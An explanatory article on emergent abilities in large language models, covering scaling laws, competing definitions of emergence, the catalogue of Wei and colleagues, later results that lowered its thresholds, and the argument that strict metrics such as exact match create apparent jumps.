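# Emergent abilities and the prediction of AI capabilities from scale

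## What is an emergent ability?

An emergent ability of a large language model is, roughly, something that small models cannot do and larger ones can, and that nobody would have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. The phrase spread in 2022, after several families of models had scored no better than guessing on certain tests across a range of sizes, then much better at some larger size. Researchers have argued ever since about both the evidence and the word "emergent". The argument matters because a developer who wants to know what the next model will be able to do, including anything dangerous, has only smaller models to go on until the next one exists.

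### Pretraining, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a large model has billions. During pretraining, the first and usually the largest phase of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a little more probability. The average error of these predictions is the pretraining loss. In its usual form, cross-entropy, it is

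L = − average of ln p(the token that came next)

A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, on that token. The loss falls to 0.69 if the probability is one half and to zero if it is one, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. By this estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

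The same paper showed how orderly the fall in loss is. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss followed a power law. For compute C, divided sensibly between model size and data, the law is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

with C₀ a constant. The exponent is tiny. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase takes 11 percent off what is left. With logarithmic scales on both axes the relation is a straight line, and some of their lines stayed straight over more than seven orders of magnitude. A fitted formula of this kind, relating performance to model size, data or compute, is a scaling law.

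The line cannot run down to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, therefore has a floor in its formula. With N parameters and D tokens,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss of an ideal predictor, and the other two terms are the price of too few parameters and too little data. Even so, these are curves fitted to experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats them as local empirical models whose slopes change from one setting to another. And the Chinchilla formula forecasts less well the further ahead it has to look, according to tests in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). Loss is smooth, then, and fairly predictable, though less so than the tidy graphs suggest.

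### Tasks and scores

People care more about whether a language model can add, translate or write programs than about its loss. Researchers test these abilities on downstream tasks, which are tasks other than the text prediction the model was trained on. Early work often used few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts some solved examples in the prompt ("12 + 35 = 47, 60 + 21 = 81"), adds an unsolved one, and lets the model continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples per prompt and did not change the model's weights. Doing a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning.

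A metric is the rule for scoring a model's output. Under exact match, an answer earns 1 if it is identical to the target and 0 otherwise, so a sum with one wrong digit earns the same score as gibberish. Under multiple-choice accuracy, the model earns 1 if it gives the correct option more probability than any other. The chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing, is near zero under exact match but 25 percent on multiple-choice questions with four options, so a score of 26 percent on such a test is little evidence of ability.

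### Smooth loss, sudden scores

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) compares the two kinds of curve. One of its examples is three-digit addition by GPT-3. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a four-option exam covering dozens of subjects. All versions under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, and the 280-billion version scored 60 percent.

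Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the loss should fall by only about 18 percent, while the addition score rose tenfold. The loss estimate comes from Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size, which assumes plenty of data and makes the loss proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters.

A model's loss can change smoothly even when its performance on one task jumps, because the loss is an average over all sorts of text. Three-digit sums make up a minute part of that text, so the model can change a great deal on sums while the average barely moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a season. They say plainly that they do not know when a jump will come or on which task, and the comparison does not help predict either.

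### The definition of Wei and colleagues

A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) published the definition that most researchers now cite. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* counts an ability as emergent when it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". This definition builds on a more general idea, that emergence happens when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". Wei, Tay and colleagues adapted that wording from the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and traced the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that you cannot work out what a large collection of particles will do by simply extrapolating from the laws that govern a few. New properties appear at each level and need their own research. *Emergence*, a physicist's review of the concept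 (McKenzie, 2025), gives the example of gold's shininess, which a single gold atom does not have.

Wei and colleagues use scale as the quantity, measured by training compute or number of parameters (later work has tried pretraining loss instead). They describe performance as staying near random up to some threshold, then rising to well above random. They call this a phase transition, a physics term for changes like the melting of ice. The threshold depends on how the models are built, since better training data may lower it.

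The paper's one-sentence definition does not quite match the picture it gives. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the rest of the paper relies on both. Taken literally, the definition would cover a professional basketball player's skills, which the player lacked at age five and acquired gradually. Wei and colleagues argue that because small models lack the ability, nobody can predict it by extrapolating from them. That follows if every smaller model performs at chance, but not if the smallest models fail and mid-sized ones partly succeed, because one could then extend a straight line through their results.

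### Four properties under one word

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, name sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties of emergent abilities and argue that the choice of metric produces both. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, found at least four uses of "emergent" in the research literature, including "not explicitly trained for" and the nearly opposite "learned from the pretraining data".

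An emergent ability may have four separate properties: it is absent in small models, it improves sharply with scale, it is unpredictable, and it was not trained for. The invented scores below show percentage accuracy for five models from one imaginary developer, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before.

| Invented task | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
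| Spelling words backwards | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 40 | 41 | 42 | 88 | 90 |
| Trick questions | 40 | 35 | 30 | 38 | 46 |
| A newly devised cipher | 12 | 21 | 30 | 39 | 48 |

Suppose that the training text is full of examples of everything except the cipher. Backwards spelling is absent in the smallest model and present in the largest, which satisfies the one-sentence definition, yet it climbs ten points at a time and anyone could have extended the line. Multiplication leaps by 46 points. But small models could already do some of it, and suppose also that the developer's previous family, built to the same recipe, leapt at exactly the same compute. Then the leap is sharp and no surprise. (Water freezes abruptly too, and a thermometer tells you when.)

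The trick questions are the reverse case. No step is bigger than eight points, but someone who had seen only the first three models would have forecast 20 percent for the last one and been wrong by 26 points. The cipher's curve is steady, predictable and above zero from the start, but the training text contained nothing like the cipher. Finding that out requires examining the training data, because no curve could show it.

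Real cases are harder to classify because a claim of sharpness needs closely spaced models. Rogers and Luccioni object that the usual sizes, such as 13, 70 and over 150 billion parameters, are too far apart to tell a jump from a steep slope. Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, conceded this in 2023 but answered that predictability differs greatly between tasks. He said that some full-size results can be predicted from models with a thousandth of the compute, while others can't be predicted even from models with half. I think Wei is right that an ability can improve gradually across closely spaced models and still surprise everyone. But his comparison is weaker than it looks. As Rogers and Luccioni note, the thousandfold figure comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, whose developers knew the target test beforehand and worked to make its result predictable, and nobody had done that for the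 other tests.

"Not trained for" is the hardest of the four to establish. Wei and colleagues say that pretraining does not explicitly include the tasks in question, but a web-sized body of text includes many things that no one deliberately put there. Rogers and Luccioni give the example of chess. ChatGPT could produce plausible (and often illegal) moves, as one would expect of a model whose training text probably included many published games. Showing that an ability owes nothing to the training data would require a method for tracing outputs back to the data that supports them, and no such method existed when Rogers and Luccioni wrote. If "not trained for" means only that the developers were unaware of the relevant data, then finding such an ability only reveals something about what the data contained.

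### The objection from complexity science

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think all this misuses the word "emergence". In complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, emergence means that a system has become organised in a way that lets a shorter description predict its behaviour. Their stock example is a fluid, whose flow can be predicted from pressure, mass and a few other bulk quantities without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. These quantities "screen off" the molecular detail. Choosing them is called coarse-graining, and it does not require an abrupt change.

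A jump in a test score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. A computer program that fails until the programmer writes its last loop goes from useless to working in one step, but nobody would call the result emergent. Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network, such as compressed representations that the model actually uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, or a reorganisation that comes with scale and allows a simpler account of what the model is doing.

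They require more evidence of emergence from language models than from fluids because the complexity has a different source. Water molecules are alike and follow simple rules, so any complexity comes from the system itself, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. Language models, like brains and economies, are "knowledge-in" systems, whose complexity comes from a rich environment. Training sets each parameter individually from a vast store of human writing, so a surprising ability may have been built up piece by piece. Their more promising examples of emergence have little to do with model size. One is OthelloGPT, a network that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. They are hesitant even about this example, because a later study described the representation as closer to a collection of separate rules of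 thumb.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, agree that an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence in Anderson's sense, and note that most of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have not been tested by this standard. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also argues that a definition based on scaling curves ignores internal mechanisms and gives the false impression that only unpredictable abilities are emergent. Physicists do not all define emergence the same way, however. McKenzie defines it by novelty, a property of the whole that the parts lack, and it remains an open question whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

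The objection seems to me correct about the word "emergent", but it doesn't change the practical question. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model needs to know whether that model will be able to, for instance, break into computer networks, and the answer matters just as much if the ability rests on a collection of rules of thumb. Evidence about internal mechanisms could still help with the forecast if a mechanism appears in a model before the score changes.

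From here on, "emergent ability" means an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and that extrapolation from the smaller ones would not have predicted. This is the sense that matters for forecasting. The point of emergence is the scale, or the loss, at which performance first rises above chance. The definition doesn't require this rise to be sharp, so sharpness has to be checked case by case. Because the definition depends on what extrapolation would have predicted, an ability can stop being emergent without any change in the models if someone finds a better way to extrapolate.

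## Which abilities were called emergent, and did the claims hold up?

Wei and colleagues compiled their 2022 catalogue from experiments that other researchers had already published. For each ability they noted the scale at which a model first did better than chance. These are some of the entries:

| Ability or technique | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
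| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Instruction tuning | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Self-consistency | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
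| Scratchpad, 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

PaLM, LaMDA and FLAN are Google models. TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers truthfully when a popular falsehood is a tempting answer, and its makers picked questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

The last four rows are techniques. Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it helps large models but has no effect on small ones or harms them. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Self-consistency samples many such answers and takes the most common one. Instruction tuning is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, and in the original experiments it worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A scratchpad also consists of written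 intermediate steps, but the model learns to produce them through further training.

Berti and colleagues count 137 abilities in the full list, many of them from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks. Two of the catalogue's authors sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by looking at their scaling curves, and labelled 67 emergent. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task qualified. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share of emergent tasks, although some of the first famous examples came from those fields.

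Listed thresholds are easy to misread because they mark where a model begins to perform a task, which may be well before it can do so reliably. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 is listed as the threshold for three-digit arithmetic, though it got only 8 percent of three-digit additions right. LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters and about five times the compute to reach the same point.

The thresholds also depend on which models existed. The next size below Gopher's 280 billion parameters was 7.1 billion, trained with about 1/43 of the compute, so "TruthfulQA emerges at 280 billion" means that the ability emerged somewhere between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters in that family. The scratchpad row shows that thresholds also depend heavily on method. A 40-million-parameter model could benefit from a scratchpad on eight-digit sums, while GPT-3, with prompting alone, needed 175 billion parameters for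 four-digit sums.

### Scoring abruptness

BIG-bench's creators had a less subjective way to find jumps. They gave each task two scores, "breakthroughness" for abruptness and "linearity" for steady improvement. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, use the same two measures. Line up the models from smallest to largest, and call the change in score from each model to the next a step. Then

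breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

where I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest came from a smaller model than the lowest did. One huge step pushes up the mean but hardly touches the median, so a curve with a single leap gets high breakthroughness and low linearity.

Suppose six models score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 percent, so the steps between them are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 46. The squared steps have a median of 1, whose square root is 1, and a mean of 424, whose square root is about 20.6. Dividing the total gain of 50 by these roots gives a breakthroughness of 50 and a linearity of about 2.4. If the scores had risen evenly from 0 to 50, every step would be 10 and both measures would equal 5.

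The formulas don't account for how far apart the models are. For example, an ability might gain exactly 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. If a developer tests it on five models from 10²⁰ to 10²⁰·⁴ FLOP, each with 26 percent more compute than the one before, and then on one at 10²⁵, the scores are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50. Breakthroughness is again 50, even though the ability improves in a straight line. Real model families are more evenly spaced. At GPT-3's eight sizes, the same ability would get about 9.5, compared with 7 if the sizes were evenly spaced.

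The breakthroughness score is erratic when there are few models. Four models give only three steps between scores, and the median is the middle-sized step. Suppose the true scores are 20, 25, 30 and 40, which gives a breakthroughness of 4. If measurement error adds 3 points to the first score and takes 3 off the third, the measured scores are 23, 25, 27 and 40, and breakthroughness more than doubles, to 8.5. With three models, as in the PaLM family, there are only two steps, whose median and mean are identical, so the two measures always agree and cannot be used to distinguish a sudden jump from steady improvement.

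Chance in training also affects the shape of a scaling curve. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on a counting task with 250 random seeds at each size (the seed fixes a run's starting weights and data order). The curve across sizes was abrupt for one seed and nearly straight for another. Most published scaling curves have one run per size.

Judging a task by formula and judging it by eye can also give different results. According to Berti and colleagues, BIG-bench's creators found high breakthroughness in a periodic table task. Wei and colleagues classified the same task as "smoothly increasing".

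### Later results for the listed abilities

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9 percent on MMLU. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first LLaMA models, reports 46.9 percent for a model with 13 billion parameters and 35.1 percent for one with 7 billion, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The smaller models' scores were partly due to longer training, since Meta's dataset had 1.4 trillion tokens and GPT-3 trained on 300 billion. But even if the 7-billion model trained on all of Meta's tokens, it used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the catalogue's threshold.

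That result doesn't contradict the older ones, because it falls between GPT-3's two largest models, in a range nobody had tested. It shows that the training recipe matters, since PaLM's smallest version, with 8 billion parameters and 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, scored 25.4 percent, which is about chance. The four LLaMA models, each roughly twice the size of the last, scored 35.1, 46.9, 57.8 and 63.4 percent. Those scores show no leap, although the climb from chance to 35 percent happened at scales below the smallest model.

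The scale needed to do well on TruthfulQA also fell. *LLaMA* reports the share of truthful answers as 0.28 for the 175-billion GPT-3, 0.33 for the 7-billion LLaMA and 0.57 for the 65-billion one. These models wrote their own answers, whereas Gopher succeeded on a multiple-choice version, so the results are only loosely comparable with the catalogue's. The catalogue's entry was already doubtful, because Wei and colleagues class BIG-bench's version of TruthfulQA as better than random but unrelated to scale in the appendix to the same paper.

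The claim that the benefits of instruction tuning were emergent failed fastest. Wei and colleagues note that another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter T5, a Google model with an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads the prompt and another writes the answer. They also cite OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback as well as instructions. Human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to much larger models. *Transformer models* (2023), a guide to model designs, records that Google later released instruction-tuned T5 models, called Flan-T5, in five sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. The largest scored 55.1 percent on MMLU, 11 points higher than GPT-3, which has about 16 times as many parameters.

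The claim about self-consistency, which means taking the majority answer from many attempts, can be checked fairly directly. The catalogue lists it as helping from 68 billion parameters up, but when Meta's researchers used it with 100 attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 11.0 to 18.1 percent.

Small models can also do better on some tasks when they write out their reasoning. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could choose which of a word's listed meanings fitted a sentence. Telling them to explain first raised Mistral-7B's score from 68.8 to 89.2 percent and Llama-3-8B's from 83.3 to 90.1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a 2025 model already trained to reason step by step, scored 92.8 without the instruction and 93.7 with it. Its developers trained it on reasoning written by a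 far larger model, so its small size understates the scale that went into it. On a harder test of fine distinctions in meaning, explaining first lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 59.1 to 56.2. These tests did not repeat the maths experiment behind the catalogue's entry, but they do rule out a general rule that chains of thought need tens of billions of parameters.

### The Word in Context case

Word in Context has the highest threshold of any ability named individually in the main list. In a typical item, a model might see "she sat on the bank of the river" and "the bank refused the loan" and have to decide whether "bank" means the same thing in both. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

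*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent with 32 solved examples in its prompt. OpenAI's researchers tried several other phrasings, but none worked well. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, had reached 69.6 percent after further training on the task. GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that involve comparing two passages. The researchers suggested that this might be because GPT-3 processes text from left to right and is trained only to predict the next token, while BERT is bidirectional, meaning that it uses the text on both sides of a word. They proposed building a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size.

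DeepMind's Chinchilla, another left-to-right model, failed with somewhat more compute than GPT-3, which seemed to support the same conclusion. Then Google scaled PaLM, also left-to-right, from 62 to 540 billion parameters, and the largest version beat chance. It used about eight times GPT-3's compute and none of the proposed changes to the architecture.

It was a modest success. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) gives PaLM's score as 64.6 percent, still below that of the older BERT model. Size alone didn't guarantee even that score. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), a left-to-right model with nearly as many parameters as PaLM scored 51.3 percent with one example in the prompt and 58.5 percent with several.

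PaLM showed that a bidirectional design was unnecessary, but not that GPT-3's design had done no harm. A different training method may well have reached the same point with less compute. *UL2* (2022) describes a 20-billion-parameter model trained partly to restore missing stretches of text. With no examples in the prompt, it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the suite of language tests that includes Word in Context. That result is an average over the suite, so it doesn't settle the question for Word in Context alone.

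Later work raises doubts about the test itself. Because newer models may have seen the original questions in training, Zhou and colleagues used a similar method to build 1,185 new pairs from WordNet, a dictionary database. Llama-3-8B got 59.1 percent right and Llama-3-70B got 75.1 percent. Human annotators re-examined 140 answers marked wrong, which models had given after explaining their reasoning, and agreed with the model on 76 of them. The disputes were often about where one meaning ends and another begins, such as whether a sports club is the same kind of "club" as a governing association.

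Small models can distinguish word meanings better than this format shows. On a set of 20 words with clearly separate senses, Llama-3-8B picked the right sense in a single sentence 83.3 percent of the time. When it had to judge whether two sentences used the same sense, it was right 65.9 percent of the time, or 75.3 percent when the prompt listed the possible senses. Part of the ability that seemed to emerge in PaLM may therefore have been skill at guessing how finely the test's makers divide up meanings.

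### Scale or order

The thresholds were not fixed, and they are best read as records of what particular models did. Those for MMLU and self-consistency fell within a year or so, and PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model had already beaten chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's largest model, with nearly twice the compute, had not.

The order in which abilities appear has held up better, at least for simple ones. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested copies of ten models, from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, saved at intervals during pretraining. They recorded when each model first passed 80 percent accuracy on each of 91 small tasks. Copying came early, then changes such as putting a word in capitals, then grammatical changes ("run" to "running"), then translation. They compared the order in every pair of models using rank correlation, which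 is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.81 and the lowest 0.64. The orders agreed much less when they instead recorded when a model reached a set fraction of its own best score on a task, which a weak model can do while still performing poorly.

This evidence concerns the order within a training run, on tasks far easier than most of the catalogue. For harder tests, a stable order would require something like the single capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The paper gives each model one number for capability, C, and each benchmark one for difficulty, D, and predicts scores from C − D using an S-shaped curve. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D, so every model would pass that mark on the benchmarks in the same order. But the paper acknowledges that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities, and Meta's results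 show one way it fails. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on nearly every common-sense test they shared but lost on MMLU, 63.4 percent to 67.5. Meta's researchers suspected that they had trained on too few books and academic papers. If so, a change in the training data can reorder abilities that depend on knowledge, and the catalogue's order is a rough guide only for models trained on similar text.

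## Are the jumps produced by the choice of metric?

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that strict scoring rules produce the jumps in Wei and colleagues' catalogue. On their account, models get gradually better at producing each token of an answer, but a strict rule turns that gradual improvement into a jump. If they are right, a researcher can remove a jump by rescoring the same answers more leniently, or use a strict rule to create one in a model that nobody had thought of as emergent.

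### From smooth loss to steep accuracy

The argument starts from the scaling law for loss. Suppose that a model's average loss on the tokens of a correct answer falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N:

loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a constant and α is negative. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability of producing the correct one, so

p = e^(−loss)

Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long (L stood for loss in earlier formulas, but here it is a length). Exact match gives credit only if every token is right. If the chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on the others, then

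accuracy ≈ p^L

A more lenient examiner could count the wrong tokens instead, and would expect to find

wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

The table shows what happens to both scores as p rises in equal steps. The last column gives the accuracy for a longer answer.

| p | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 5 | Accuracy, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 | 0.0001% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 | 0.004% |
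| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 | 0.08% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 | 12% |

Suppose the probability p of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In a five-token answer, the number of wrong tokens falls by half a token on average at each step, but accuracy on the whole answer rises by 5 percentage points, then 9, 16 and 26. Accuracy on a 20-token answer stays close to zero until p reaches about 0.8, even though p has been rising at the same rate throughout.

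The formula fits GPT-3's results on three-digit addition fairly well. The score was under 1 percent for the small versions, then 8 and 80 percent for the two largest. If each answer has three digits and each digit is one token, the chance of getting a single digit right is the cube root of the score, which is less than 0.22 for the small versions, then 0.43 and 0.93. Between the two largest models, a 13-fold increase in size raises the score tenfold but only slightly more than doubles the chance of getting each digit right.

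The derivation has a gap, however. Scaling laws describe the average loss over all kinds of text, but the argument depends on a smooth fall in loss on the answers to one task. For p to rise from 0.5 to 0.9, that loss has to shrink from 0.69 to 0.11, a factor of 6.6. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for model size, this would take about 60 billion times as many parameters. The loss on a task that models learn within a hundredfold or so increase in size must therefore fall much faster than the average, and a smooth fall in the average doesn't guarantee a smooth fall on the task. Schaeffer and colleagues note that they use the power law only as an illustration and that any smooth fall would do, but whether the fall is smooth has to be checked for each task.

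### Why small tests read zero

A strict metric also makes it harder to see that a small model has any ability. A model with p = 0.3 gets a five-token answer right 0.24 percent of the time. On a test with 100 questions, it has a 78 percent chance of scoring zero. With 2,000 questions, it should get about five right, and its chance of scoring zero drops below 1 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution. A test can't measure a success rate much smaller than one divided by its number of questions. Counting wrong tokens avoids most of the problem. The same model gets about 3.5 of the five tokens wrong on average, whereas random digits would get 4.5 wrong, and a test of 100 questions is easily enough to detect that difference.

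### The three tests

The first test used GPT-3 and its instruction-trained versions, because the public could query them. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models of four sizes to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the answers by exact match and by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If each digit is a token and the correct answer is 9724, then 9742 has an edit distance of 2 and 924 has a distance of 1.

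Performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply when measured by exact match, but the same outputs showed steady improvement when measured by edit distance. The researchers then generated more test questions and found that every model scored above chance even by exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

Berti and colleagues are unconvinced. They point out that accuracy on the longer answers still rises from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent at the largest size, and that the plot with the extra data looks smooth partly because its vertical axis is logarithmic. They are right about the leap, but a logarithmic axis is a reasonable way to check whether the small models' scores were already rising before it, which is what a forecaster would want to know.

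They also object to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic, since answering 2724 instead of 9724 is only one edit away but off by 7,000. This objection matters less for the argument, which is about how many tokens the model gets right rather than how close its answer is to the correct number.

A more serious weakness is that there were only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last step is a 26-fold increase with nothing in between, so the results can't show whether performance rises smoothly or jumps across that range.

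For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly at a certain scale, it should show up under any sensible metric. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence by the breakthroughness formula. In Jason Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent tasks, four metrics did, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade (BIG-bench's name for multiple-choice accuracy), accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases.

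The 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses each metric. If nearly all its tasks used those two, nearly all the emergent cases would involve them whatever the cause. And some of the other 37, such as a score for gender bias, suit only a few tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-bench often applies several metrics to the same task, so a real jump could have shown up on more than one of them. But the formula-based count also depends on a strict cutoff. According to Berti and colleagues, a task needed an emergence score above 100 to count as emergent, while a task on which four models scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get only 8.5.

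A few jumps would probably also appear by chance, because BIG-bench offers so many possible curves. Schaeffer and colleagues count 220 or more tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, which makes some 88,000 curves (their paper gives about a million, apparently a mistake).

The researchers also rescored the LaMDA models, whose BIG-bench outputs were public, using the Brier score. For a multiple-choice test, this is

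Brier score = average over questions of Σ (y − q)²

where q is the probability that the model gives to an option, y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and the sum runs over the options. Lower is better. Suppose that a question has two options and a larger model raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51. The multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score moves only from 0.52 to 0.48. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under this metric. The comparison was small, though. Berti and colleagues count three tasks, one of which had not jumped under the original metric either.

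A cutoff on each question is not enough to make a test's overall score jump. The score is an average over many questions, so it climbs gradually if they flip from wrong to right at different scales. It rises steeply only if many of them flip at about the same scale, and the metric alone doesn't explain why they would.

The third test produced jumps on purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues chose image models because they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities there. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, explains the absence by noting that vision researchers don't use such harsh metrics. The team tried three kinds of network:

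- Autoencoders, which compress a picture and then rebuild it, improved smoothly with size when judged by their average error. When the team counted only pictures rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.
- Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, got steadily better at recognising single handwritten digits. Their scores rose much more sharply when they had to recognise up to five in a row to get any credit.
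- Transformers, the design behind language models, showed the same pattern when they had to classify several handwritten characters without a mistake.

These experiments prove that a strict metric alone can create an apparent jump, but not that strict metrics created the jumps in language models. The rescored arithmetic and LaMDA results are therefore stronger evidence about those jumps.

### What Wei and colleagues had already found

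Wei and colleagues had already warned in their 2022 paper that scoring long answers by exact match may make small, accumulating improvements look like emergence. They called this "at best an incomplete explanation", because many of their examples were classification tasks, in which the model only has to choose an option. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading also has a cutoff, which they removed by using the Brier score.

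Wei and colleagues had also run a test, measuring the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA seemed emergent. On all six, the loss was already improving at model sizes where the ordinary score was still close to chance. So the small models were getting better in a way the score didn't show, as the metric explanation predicts.

But other details fit the explanation less well. On the three tasks where the model had to write an answer, the loss curve had an "elbow", a point where the loss began to fall faster, at the same scale where the score began to rise sharply. In his 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei singles out one of these tasks, transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet. The bend in its loss curve is large, and he considers it hard to predict from the smaller models.

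In the three classification tasks, the average log-probability of the correct option rose as the models grew, but so did that of the wrong options. Both could rise because the larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, and an average of logarithms is very sensitive to probabilities near zero. The models were becoming less overconfident, which lowers the loss without any improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones. The two averages separated only at a larger scale, where accuracy rose substantially.

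Wei and colleagues then rescored three writing tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. Two of these metrics were BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words and phrases in an answer with those in a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues counter that partial credit doesn't make a metric gradual. BLEU multiplies scores for matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. A perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. This is a good reply for BLEU and ROUGE, but it doesn't cover the third partial-credit metric, BLEURT, or the elbows in the loss.

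### Errors that depend on each other

The formula p^L assumes that mistakes are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that they are not, but defend the formula as an approximation that reproduces the published curves reasonably well.

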